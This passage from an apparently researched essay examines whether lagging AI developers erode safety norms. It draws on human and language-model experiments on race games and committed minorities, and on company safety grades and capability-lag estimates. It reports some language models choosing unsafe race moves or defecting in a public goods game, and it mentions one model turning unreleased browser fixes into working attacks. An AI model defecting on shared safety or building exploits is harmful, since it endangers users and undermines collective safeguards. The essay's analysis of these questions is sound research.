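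The preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a weaker result, with the coefficient falling to 0.282 (p = 0.057). This may understate how much players matched each other. The partners were strangers, so if both were unusually unsafe, they may have influenced each other, and this analysis counts some of that influence as part of the pair's general level of unsafe play.

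Leaders seem to match a rival's unsafe move at least as readily as laggards do. Among players who had just been safe, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move is about 0.83 for a player one step ahead and 0.39 for a player one step behind. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the registered analysis shows a larger one in the same direction (p = 0.059). A leader whose rival has just moved unsafely has seen its lead shrink by half a step, so it may be defending what remains.

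### Whether falling behind makes players unsafe

The paper's title claims that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for matching. In the regression described above, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players were less likely to be unsafe when they were ahead. If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

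Moreover, that coefficient applies only when both players were safe in the previous round. The paper's interaction terms give the association for the other cases:

| Previous round | Coefficient per step of lead | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| Both players safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
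| Both players unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

The paper doesn't test the last three coefficients separately, but the reversal for players who had just been unsafe is significant (p = 0.011). Since players were unsafe in about 58% of their choices, both players can have been safe in at most about 42% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, players who were behind were only slightly more likely, or were less likely, to be unsafe than players who were ahead.

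These figures could still hide a tendency to take risks when behind, because people who like unsafe moves tend to get ahead by making them. Suppose that half of all players are unsafe 80% of the time and the other half 40%, whatever their position. After one round, those who are ahead will be unsafe 67% of the time and those who are behind 50%. A fear of falling behind would have to outweigh this sorting to show up in the data. The regression that controls for the first move removes some of the sorting, which may be why its coefficient is more negative.

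*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. We can't infer from this how leaders behave, because under the rules, the player in each pair who has made more unsafe moves by the end of the race wins.

The rules also gave laggards a financial reason to be unsafe. A player who is certain to lose never faces a setback, so an unsafe move earns it 1.4 units at no risk. For a player who is certain to win a nine-round race, each unsafe move adds a ninth of the maximum risk. If that maximum is 90%, the player loses about 11 units on average to gain 1.4. If it is 10%, the player loses only a little over 1 unit, so position should barely affect a player who cares only about money. If laggards were still more unsafe than leaders at 10%, fear of falling behind would be a better explanation than money. The published regressions combine the three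 groups when estimating the effect of position, so they can't separate the two explanations.

Few participants played as if they were trying to catch up. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorts 341 of them into four groups by how they played. About half mostly started unsafe and then responded to their rival, 39% started cautiously, and 5.6% were in a group the study describes as catching up. The groups overlap a good deal, so these shares are rough.

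### Position and risk in other contests

Sport provides a better test of how position affects risk-taking because an athlete's rank can change a lot within one competition. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at major championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so Genakos and Pagliero could see both how much risk each lifter chose and whether the lift succeeded. They could also compare the same athlete at different ranks within a competition.

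As lifters' rank fell from first to sixth, the weight they attempted rose by about 1.8 kilograms, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place, the extra risk shrank, and beyond seventeenth place there was no clear difference from the leader. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking. In the models of AI races that include luck, there is a similar difference between a laggard with a real chance of overtaking and one with little to gain from a gamble.

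But a failed lift doesn't erase a lifter's earlier successes, while a serious AI accident could ruin a company. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022) studies a risk closer to cutting corners, which improves performance immediately but may lead to a large loss. Using data from professional biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, it finds that athletes take more of these risks when they have more competitors and when the standings are closer.

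People who fall behind may take risks out of professional pride as well as for prizes. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see a ranking, and also when their pay depended on relative performance. Students did so only in the second case. An ordinary online sample might therefore understate how strongly executives react to falling behind, though running an AI company is very different from these investment tasks.

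Not every study finds that laggards take more risk. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that started a contest from unequal positions. The results didn't support the theoretical prediction that teams lagging behind would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose.

Experiments on patent races, in which players invest to reach a discovery first, suggest that some laggards reduce their effort instead. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* assigned players their starting positions, which avoids the sorting problem in the AI race experiment. Players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) found that stronger competition in the laboratory led evenly matched firms to invest more in research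 and laggards to invest less, particularly over short horizons. However, an older experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind.

But a laggard that invests less isn't necessarily more careful. A follower in a patent race catches up by spending money, whereas an AI developer can try to catch up by skipping tests, which saves money. A laggard that has given up on matching the leader's budget might therefore find shortcuts more attractive. The patent experiments didn't test this because their players had no shortcuts to take.

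Whether a leader should copy a laggard's gamble depends partly on whether the two gambles succeed or fail together. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied this in a two-person contest and found that participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is one point ahead and that a risky method changes a player's score by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If only the laggard gambles, it overtakes the leader 16% of the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, the laggard overtakes 24% of the time, so gambling makes the leader worse off. If their results are always the same, the laggard never overtakes.

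The AI race game resembles the last case, because an unsafe move always gains exactly half a step, so a leader who matches its rival's move keeps its lead. A leading AI developer that took the same shortcut as its rival might be in a similar position. If it took a different shortcut, it might only increase its chance of losing the lead.

### A strategy that starts unsafe

Many participants were unsafe in the first round and then responded to their rival's moves. To represent this, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy to Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe. The new strategy starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's previous move. They call it Conditionally Antisocial Safe, but "Unsafe First" is easier to remember.

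When Unsafe First plays Always Safe, it gains half a step in the first round, copies its rival's safe moves from then on, and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, its single unsafe move gives it only a 10% chance of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 each for two Always Safe players. A safety norm among developers who never respond to rivals could therefore break down if one developer takes a single risk early and acts safely afterwards.

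Conditionally Safe is harder for Unsafe First to invade. It responds to the unsafe first move with an unsafe move of its own, while Unsafe First copies its safe one, so the two swap roles every round. Unsafe First wins if the race has an odd number of rounds and ties if the number is even. Either way, it plays unsafe about half the time and faces about half the maximum risk. Under the game's rules, it earns an average of about 62 units when the maximum risk is 60% and about 47 when it is 90%. Two Conditionally Safe players earn 59 each, so Unsafe First can invade at 60% but not at 90%. The break-even point is a maximum risk of about 65%.

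When two Unsafe First players meet, each starts unsafe and then copies the other's unsafe moves for the rest of the race, so they behave exactly like Always Unsafe players.

Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of 100 that imitates successful strategies. The next table shows which strategy prevailed when imitation was strong, with the predicted rates of unsafe play that *Humans Are More Diverse* gives for that setting.

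| Maximum setback risk | Prevailing strategy | Predicted unsafe moves | Participants' unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Unsafe First | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The prediction for 90% is badly wrong. In theory, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% should make an almost entirely unsafe population almost entirely safe, but participants behaved much the same at both levels. This is a reason to doubt the sharp thresholds in the evolutionary models, at least as predictions of how people behave the first time they play.

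The model fits much better when imitation is very weak and players often switch strategies at random. At the best-fitting strength, a player has only a 52.5% chance of copying someone who earns ten units more. But players who chose among the four strategies at random would be unsafe exactly half the time, because each strategy has a counterpart with safe and unsafe moves swapped. The observed rates aren't far from half, so much of the improvement could come from adding noise, and the better fit isn't strong evidence that imitation explains the results.

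The participants also had little chance to imitate anyone successful, because they played one race and never saw how other pairs had done.

Conditionally Safe also succeeds at 90% partly because the rules spare losers from setbacks. If losers faced the same risk as winners, nobody in an Always Unsafe population would gain by switching to any of the other strategies, so unsafe conduct could persist even at the highest risk level.

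### From paired strangers to companies

In the human experiment, people tended to respond to a rival's shortcut by taking one themselves, even though the screen showed their own risk rising. They didn't need a strong taste for gambling to do so. This makes one step in the argument about AI companies more believable, because executives who saw a rival gaining ground might well feel the same pressure.

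But those executives would rarely see a rival's safety decisions as clearly as the participants did. They also have boards, regulators and reputations to think about, and they can usually take longer over a decision than the experiment's two-minute limit. As in the original race game, a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it.

The experiment also had no safety norm to overturn, which is a more basic problem. Each pair began with no history or shared expectation of safe conduct, and most of their moves were unsafe. The results therefore describe how two evenly matched strangers behave in a new race. A group that had been safe for many rounds might respond differently to one unsafe newcomer, perhaps by forgiving it or punishing it together.

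The race was also too short for a leader to wait and see what a laggard's shortcut achieved, which a company with a long lead could do. Researchers could test the idea of a reckless laggard directly by handicapping one randomly chosen player in a larger group and exposing every player to setbacks, whether or not they won. None of the experiments described here has both features.

### Language models in the same race

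*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, reports how language models played the same two-player game. In each round, a prompt described the state of the race and the model replied with a safe or unsafe move. The study compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
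| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't play like the participants. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each group's moves and measured how heavily the predictions relied on different kinds of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of this reliance for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, at 51%, although it was unsafe far less often than they were.

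The language models also responded very differently to risk. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices between 12% and 15% of the time at all three levels of maximum risk (10%, 60% and 90%). Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe choices fell from 100% at the lowest level to 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every choice at the lowest level and almost none at the highest, and its average of 33% across the three levels suggests that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. This pattern would earn a pair of identical players the most, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones only when the maximum risk is below about 13%. It is unclear whether the model worked this out.

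People varied more than any of the language models. Grouping similar sequences of moves from all the players produced eleven common patterns. The human participants displayed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three, all mostly safe. A field of near-identical players could make a safety norm look either very secure or hopeless, depending on which model was playing, and we would learn little from it about a field with a few reckless members.

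Because a model can make a plausible move without understanding the race, the researchers tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with openly available weights, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up the payoffs for a single round without error. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37.0% of the time, updated the state after a move 22.2% of the time and calculated an expected payoff 16.7% of the time. Overall, 59.1% of its answers were right, with 75.6% accuracy on questions that came with a correct calculation and 52.1% on those that did not.

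Qwen's choices also depended on how the game was presented. Under the same rules, it chose the unsafe move 60.8% of the time with a card describing each move's immediate consequences and 52.0% of the time without the card. In another test, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story about the race. The story affected Qwen's choices when P meant safe but not when Q did. Qwen had failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves can't be interpreted as a considered response to the incentives.

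The published comprehension results cover Qwen and not the seven models in the comparison. Larger models may well understand the game better, but the similarity of their moves to human ones can't establish that they do.

### Position in races of three to five

The same study extends the race to groups of three, four or five copies of either GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. Some versions of the prompt described the company's executive as cautious or willing to take risks. The next table gives GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe moves by its position before each move.

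| Description of the executive | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

With no description in the prompt, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was behind, as the falling-behind account predicts. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, it was unsafe more often when it was ahead. The researchers attribute this reversal to the same kind of sorting that affects the human data, since copies that had already made many unsafe moves were more likely to be in the lead. They don't claim that leading caused the model to take more risk.

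The result without a description doesn't isolate the effect of position either. In those races, an average of more than two copies shared the lead each round. A copy could therefore count as a leader simply because no copy had cut a corner yet, but it could be last only if every other copy had already cut corners more often than it had. Some of the difference between 19.7% and 33.1% could come from the rivals' earlier conduct. That seems less likely for GPT-5-nano than for people, because its moves in the two-player game depended much more on the gap between the players than on the rival's last move.

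Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. With no description, it was unsafe in 83.6% of its choices when leading and 86.5% when last.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. A larger group also changes the payoffs, because more players share the same market. Ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level are too few to separate these effects from chance.

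The description of the executive mattered far more than position or group size. When GPT-5.4-nano was leading, 3.3% of its choices were unsafe if the prompt described a cautious executive, and 99.3% were unsafe if it described a risk-seeking one. If a company let such a model decide when to skip tests, the wording of its instructions could matter more than whether the company was ahead. The human experiment is the better guide for companies whose managers make these decisions themselves, since the managers' attitude to risk doesn't come from a prompt.

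## Experiments on committed minorities and conventions

In the race models, unsafe conduct spreads because it benefits those who adopt it. Experiments on social conventions test another way for behaviour to spread, in which a few people stick to a behaviour, whatever the consequences for them, until everyone else adopts it. Researchers call these people a committed minority. In the best-known experiment, a committed minority of about 25% of the group was enough to overturn an established convention.

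Members of the minority in these experiments differ from the others only in that they never change their choice. Nobody is ahead or behind, so the results are about stubborn minorities in general rather than laggards in particular.

### The naming experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs and each typed a name for the same pictured face. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's.

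Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, whom the other players couldn't identify, then all began entering a different name and continued until the end.

The ten groups formed five pairs, each made up of two groups of equal size. One group in each pair had a minority of less than 25%, and the other had a larger one. Centola and colleagues give the overall range of minority sizes as 15% to 35%. All the smaller minorities failed, including one of 21%. In their groups, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the last round. All the larger minorities, which ranged from 25% to 31%, succeeded, and at least 72% of the other players adopted the new name. In one pair, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

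The groups also differed in size, in the names they had settled on and in the length of their trials, which averaged about 45 rounds. In two of the five pairs, the confederates had also helped to establish the first name, to save time. Ten groups are enough to show that a tipping point exists in this task, but too few to locate it precisely. A minority close to the threshold might also fail only because the trial ends too soon.

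### Why a quarter can be enough

It is odd that a quarter is enough, because a player who switches at that point will mismatch with most partners. The new name pays better only when more than half the group uses it.

Centola and colleagues explain the result through memory. In their model, a player remembers the names that partners used in the last M encounters and plays the most common one. With M at about 12, this rule predicted 80% of the participants' choices.

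The tipping point can be calculated from the rule. If 21% of a large group is committed to the new name, each remembered encounter has a 21% chance of featuring it. The new name makes up most of a player's last 12 encounters only about 1.5% of the time (counting half of the ties). The few players who switch make the new name slightly more common, which leads a few more to switch, but the process stalls when about 2% have switched. If 25% is committed, about 3.4% switch at first, which is just enough to keep the process going until everyone has switched. The tipping point is 24.2%, which matches the simulations in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

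The threshold therefore depends on how much people remember. In the simulations, it is just over 10% if players remember four encounters but 40% if they remember a hundred, because the new name is seldom overrepresented by chance in a long memory.

The threshold also depends on how much a match on each name pays. If a match on the new name paid twice as much as a match on the old one, a minority of less than 10% would be enough. If the old name paid twice as much, the threshold would be about 43%, by the calculation above.

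Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed simulations and empirical studies and also found that change typically occurs at around 25%, but with a range of 10% to 43%. It adds that change may not occur at all if people are resistant. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes 2021 experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, which showed that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. It is therefore useful to ask which of these features a particular field has.

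### Language models in the same task

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar task with copies of a language model. In each encounter, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter, and their prompts included a record of their last few encounters. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Populations settled on a shared letter without any central instruction.

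When the choice was between Q and M, populations that started from scratch settled on M more often. The researchers then started populations with everyone already using one letter, and counted how many committed copies it took to make the rest switch:

| Model | Population | Needed to displace M, the favoured letter | Needed to displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
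| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the Llama 3.1 population, every copy abandoned Q even when none were committed. With Llama 2, committed copies had to make up two thirds of the population to displace M. The Llama 3 row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because that test used a shorter memory and fewer runs.

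A favoured letter is harder to displace because the models respond unequally to equivalent evidence for each letter. Llama 3.1 had no clear preference between Q and M before its first encounter. But a copy that had matched on Q and then met a partner using M switched to M 94% of the time, while a copy with the opposite experience switched to Q only 84% of the time. Over many encounters, such differences move the population towards M and return it there after a disturbance, so a committed minority promoting Q has to overcome this bias as well as the existing agreement.

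These models date from 2023 and 2024, but later work with other models has found the same asymmetry. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models and calculated thresholds for very large populations. With a DeepSeek model and one pair of words, a committed group of 3% of the population could replace the first word with the second, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were closer, at 21% and 29%. Some changes happened spontaneously, and others were impossible however large the committed group was.

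*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that small populations settle less reliably on the favoured word than large ones. The population size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two copies of a model to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A threshold measured in a large population may therefore be little use for predicting what happens among six developers, even if the developers were language models.

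Flint and colleagues also found that a minority too small to replace one convention with another directly can sometimes do it in two steps, by first establishing a third convention. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention needed less total commitment than the direct change. A safety norm might erode in a similar way, with shortened tests as the intermediate step, but this is speculation, because all the conventions in the study offered equal rewards.

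The agreement between these studies is weaker support than it looks. Baronchelli is an author of the human experiment and of both studies that measured how many committed copies are needed to change a convention, and all three use versions of the same naming task.

### Agreeing on a name and agreeing to be careful

The 25% figure can't be carried over to AI safety because the incentives differ. The next table compares average payoffs per round in the naming experiment with those in the short race at a setback risk of 0.7.

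| Share of others who have switched | New name | Old name | Unsafe developer | Safe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 cents | 10 cents | 45.7 | 51 |
| Half | 0 | 0 | 34 | 26 |
| All | 10 cents | −10 cents | 23 | 0.6 |

Players who want to change a name have a reason to recruit others, because they do best when everyone has adopted the new one. An unsafe developer, however, wins every race when everyone else is still safe, so it has a reason to keep its shortcuts to itself.

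The percentages also measure different things. In the naming task, the new name gives a higher payoff once half the players use it. A committed quarter succeeds only because the others judge by a small sample of encounters and the committed players never abandon the new name. In the race game, the critical share is the point at which unsafe conduct starts to give a higher payoff. It is just under a fifth of the field at a setback risk of 0.7 and more than four fifths at 0.9, so a quarter would be more than enough at the lower risk but far too few at the higher.

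Even if the 25% threshold applied to frontier AI, it would be too coarse to be useful. In a field of six developers, one is 17% and two are 33%, so the threshold would mean only that one stubborn firm would fail to change the norm and two would succeed. Centola and colleagues also tested no group smaller than 20.

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) distinguishes conventions from norms. A convention selects one of several equivalent options, such as which side of the pavement to walk on, while groups often enforce a norm by punishing those who break it. In the naming task, a lone deviant is penalized by failing to match other participants, but in a race, an unsafe developer may face no penalty unless its rivals or a regulator impose one.

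Restoring a norm that puts its followers at a disadvantage is also harder than changing a name. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that in collective action problems, those who move first often lose heavily, even when everyone would like the change. A safe developer in an otherwise unsafe short race earns 0.6 per round instead of 23. A committed minority of careful developers would have to bear that loss until the others followed.

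### A minority that breaks a costly norm

A public goods game resembles a safety norm more closely, because players gain by leaving the contributions to others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put language models in groups of five. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The experiment multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.32 tokens for each one they contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended with 32 tokens instead of 20, but a player who gave nothing while the other four gave everything ended with 45.6.

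Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in almost every round when each played only with copies of itself and could not communicate. Under the same conditions, Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus never did. When the players could talk, four copies of Claude and one of Qwen kept cooperation at 99.5% for all 20 rounds without any enforcement. In mixed groups that included both Qwen and Grok, these two models drifted towards contributing nothing. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group of five can withstand one defector but not two.

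Which model defected, and which models it played with, seem to have mattered at least as much as whether there was one defector or two. Removing the enforcer reduced cooperation by at least 9 percentage points in every mixed group that included Qwen, including one without Grok. The mixed group with Grok but no Qwen lost only half a point. The study also counts any positive contribution as cooperation, so a group can have a high cooperation rate even if its members contribute little.

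Enforcement had a clearer effect. When the mixed groups elected a manager who could punish and reward players, all of them cooperated at least 99% of the time. But Qwen and Grok weren't committed defectors, since both contributed more when the conditions changed. A developer determined to skip its tests might not respond the same way.

### Persistence, visibility and strength

The percentages don't transfer, but some of the mechanisms probably do. The naming minority succeeds because it keeps using the new name while others waver. A laggard that can win only by skipping tests may be just as persistent, because at almost any setback risk it has nothing to gain by becoming careful. Persistence can also protect a norm. *SODE* (2026) cites 2017 work by Mao and colleagues on "resilient cooperators", who don't defect first but respond if a partner defects. Such players can lessen the collapse of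 cooperation that often comes towards the end of a repeated game. A leader that can continue its tests in full view of its rivals might have a similar effect.

The change a committed minority causes can last after the minority is gone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each copy of a model saw a list of what the other copies supported and then chose a side, with no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing. In one case, the researchers took a population of 50 copies and added 35 that never changed their opinion. The original 50 switched sides and didn't switch back after the researchers removed the 35. If developers behaved like this, a norm that a reckless firm had broken might not return even if the firm failed.

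The copies responded to the opinions they could see, so De Marzo and colleagues warn that a minority that posts more than others can have the influence of a much larger one. Similarly, developers that hide their shortcuts could make a safety norm look more widely followed than it is, while one widely reported lapse might persuade others that everyone is taking shortcuts.

The strength of the existing convention matters most of all in these experiments. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of a copy supporting an option closely follows

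½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m is the option's lead among the opinions it sees, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference for the option. Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.2, so that a copy facing an even split picks its preferred option 69% of the time. Under their equations, stubborn copies would have to make up about 28% of the whole population to overturn an established opinion that the others preferred. They would need 16% if the others had no preference and only 4% if the others preferred the alternative.

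Agreement based only on conformity is therefore much easier to overturn than agreement on something people would choose for themselves. In another of the study's cases, the population strongly preferred renewable energy, and it took 225 stubborn copies to push the 50 ordinary ones the other way. Once the stubborn copies were gone, the population went back to its original opinion. Developers who test their systems because they fear an accident or would be liable for one would presumably be harder to shift than developers who test because everyone else does.

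## What leading and lagging developers have done

The idea that careless laggards erode the standards of leading AI companies assumes that laggards take fewer precautions than leaders, that cutting corners helps them catch up, and that leaders relax their standards in response. Leaders might instead keep or raise their standards. As of early December 2026, there is fairly good evidence that laggards take fewer precautions, but very little that any leader has lowered its standards because of a laggard.

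### Whether laggards take fewer precautions

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used company documents, benchmark results and a survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026.

The index measures safety practices, not position in the race, so the next table pairs its scores with a measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces this measure by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The table shows six of the nine companies, each with a strong model it had released by May 2026. The safety score runs from 0 to 4.3.

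| Company | Model | Capability score | Safety score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.01 | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.66 | C+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 0.87 | D− |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 0.88 | D− |

The other three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all received failing grades, with scores between 0.33 and 0.65.

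The three most capable companies have the three best safety grades, as the claim predicts. But being close to the frontier evidently doesn't make a company careful, since Meta's model is about one point behind Anthropic's, well within Epoch's margin of error, and its safety score is half of Anthropic's.

The grades partly reflect whether a company has published a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities it would consider dangerous and the safeguards it would then add. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not. The reviewers found that xAI's framework has no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. The three leaders also bring in outside testers and test versions of their models that don't refuse requests, to see what the models are capable of.

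But the grades depend partly on how much a developer discloses, so a careful but secretive one would score badly. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit the way it develops models. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

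The leaders' own grades are mediocre, and their testing practices fall short of a safety norm. The reviewers found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do dangerous things, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a model was already in broad use inside the company.

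If having no published framework counted as unsafe conduct, four of the nine companies (44%) would be unsafe. That is above the 40% critical share that the basic race game gives for a setback risk of 0.75, yet the five companies with frameworks have kept them. This rough check shows little, because a company without a published framework may still test its models and one with a framework may ignore it.

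The gap between the two groups seems to be growing, mostly because the lower grades have fallen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) described a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest. In the following July's edition, xAI and DeepSeek dropped from a D to an F and Z.ai from a D to a D−, while OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, and Meta improved from a D to a D+. The two editions aren't strictly comparable because the newer one added indicators for military use and the handling of harmful incidents.

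### Behind, open and careless

Lagging developers are not necessarily open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Open-weight developers are also not necessarily careless, though discussions of laggards often focus on them.

xAI offered its Grok 4 model only as an online service, and it still received a failing grade. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is also available only as a service, but it has a lower capability score than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI is a leader that has released open weights too. Its gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and scores about nine points lower. Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, but it answered the safety survey, and the reviewers considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

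Open weights raise their own safety problem because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. In December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models had done worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The day before, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced another index, of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

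Both comparisons test the finished model, not what its developer did before release. A company might carefully establish that a model is too weak to do serious harm, then publish it with few safeguards. The model would do badly on a test of refusals even though the company had taken precautions.

But a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai. Epoch AI's researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This result is a reason to doubt the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing that a follower adds no danger until it reaches the frontier.

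### Whether cutting corners closes the gap

Epoch has estimated several times how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones:

| Date of estimate | What Epoch measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6 to 7 months |

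The real lag may be longer than the estimates for general capability suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones indicate. If that also applied to Epoch's estimate for May 2026, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. Leaders may also withhold their best systems. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so comparisons of generally available models would have understated its lead.

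A developer that trails by a few months can close a meaningful part of the gap by taking shortcuts. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security, as described below. A developer four months behind would make up about a third of the gap by avoiding one delay of that length.

However, Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while the safety grades of several open-weight developers fell. In the race game, by contrast, a laggard that skips its tests gains half a month on a careful leader every month at the game's usual speeds, so a three-month lag would vanish in half a year.

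Open-weight developers differ from leaders in more than their precautions, so this isn't a fair test of the game. Many have much less computing power, and they might have fallen further behind if they had tested more. But their lag suggests that any speed they gain by taking fewer precautions is too small to overcome their other disadvantages.

Laggards can also catch up without taking shortcuts on safety. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and the exact ratio may be wrong. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Better training methods, published research or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could explain this.

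xAI's record suggests that neither computing power nor a lack of caution is enough. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than seven times the computation of GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Meta, meanwhile, released a model close to the frontier in April 2026, around the time that its safety grade was improving. One company moving in each direction proves little, but neither case fits the idea that carelessness is what brings laggards closer.

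The claim that shortcuts help laggards catch up is plausible but mostly untested. Better evidence would come from comparing how long similar developers take to release similar models with and without extensive testing.

### Permission to relax

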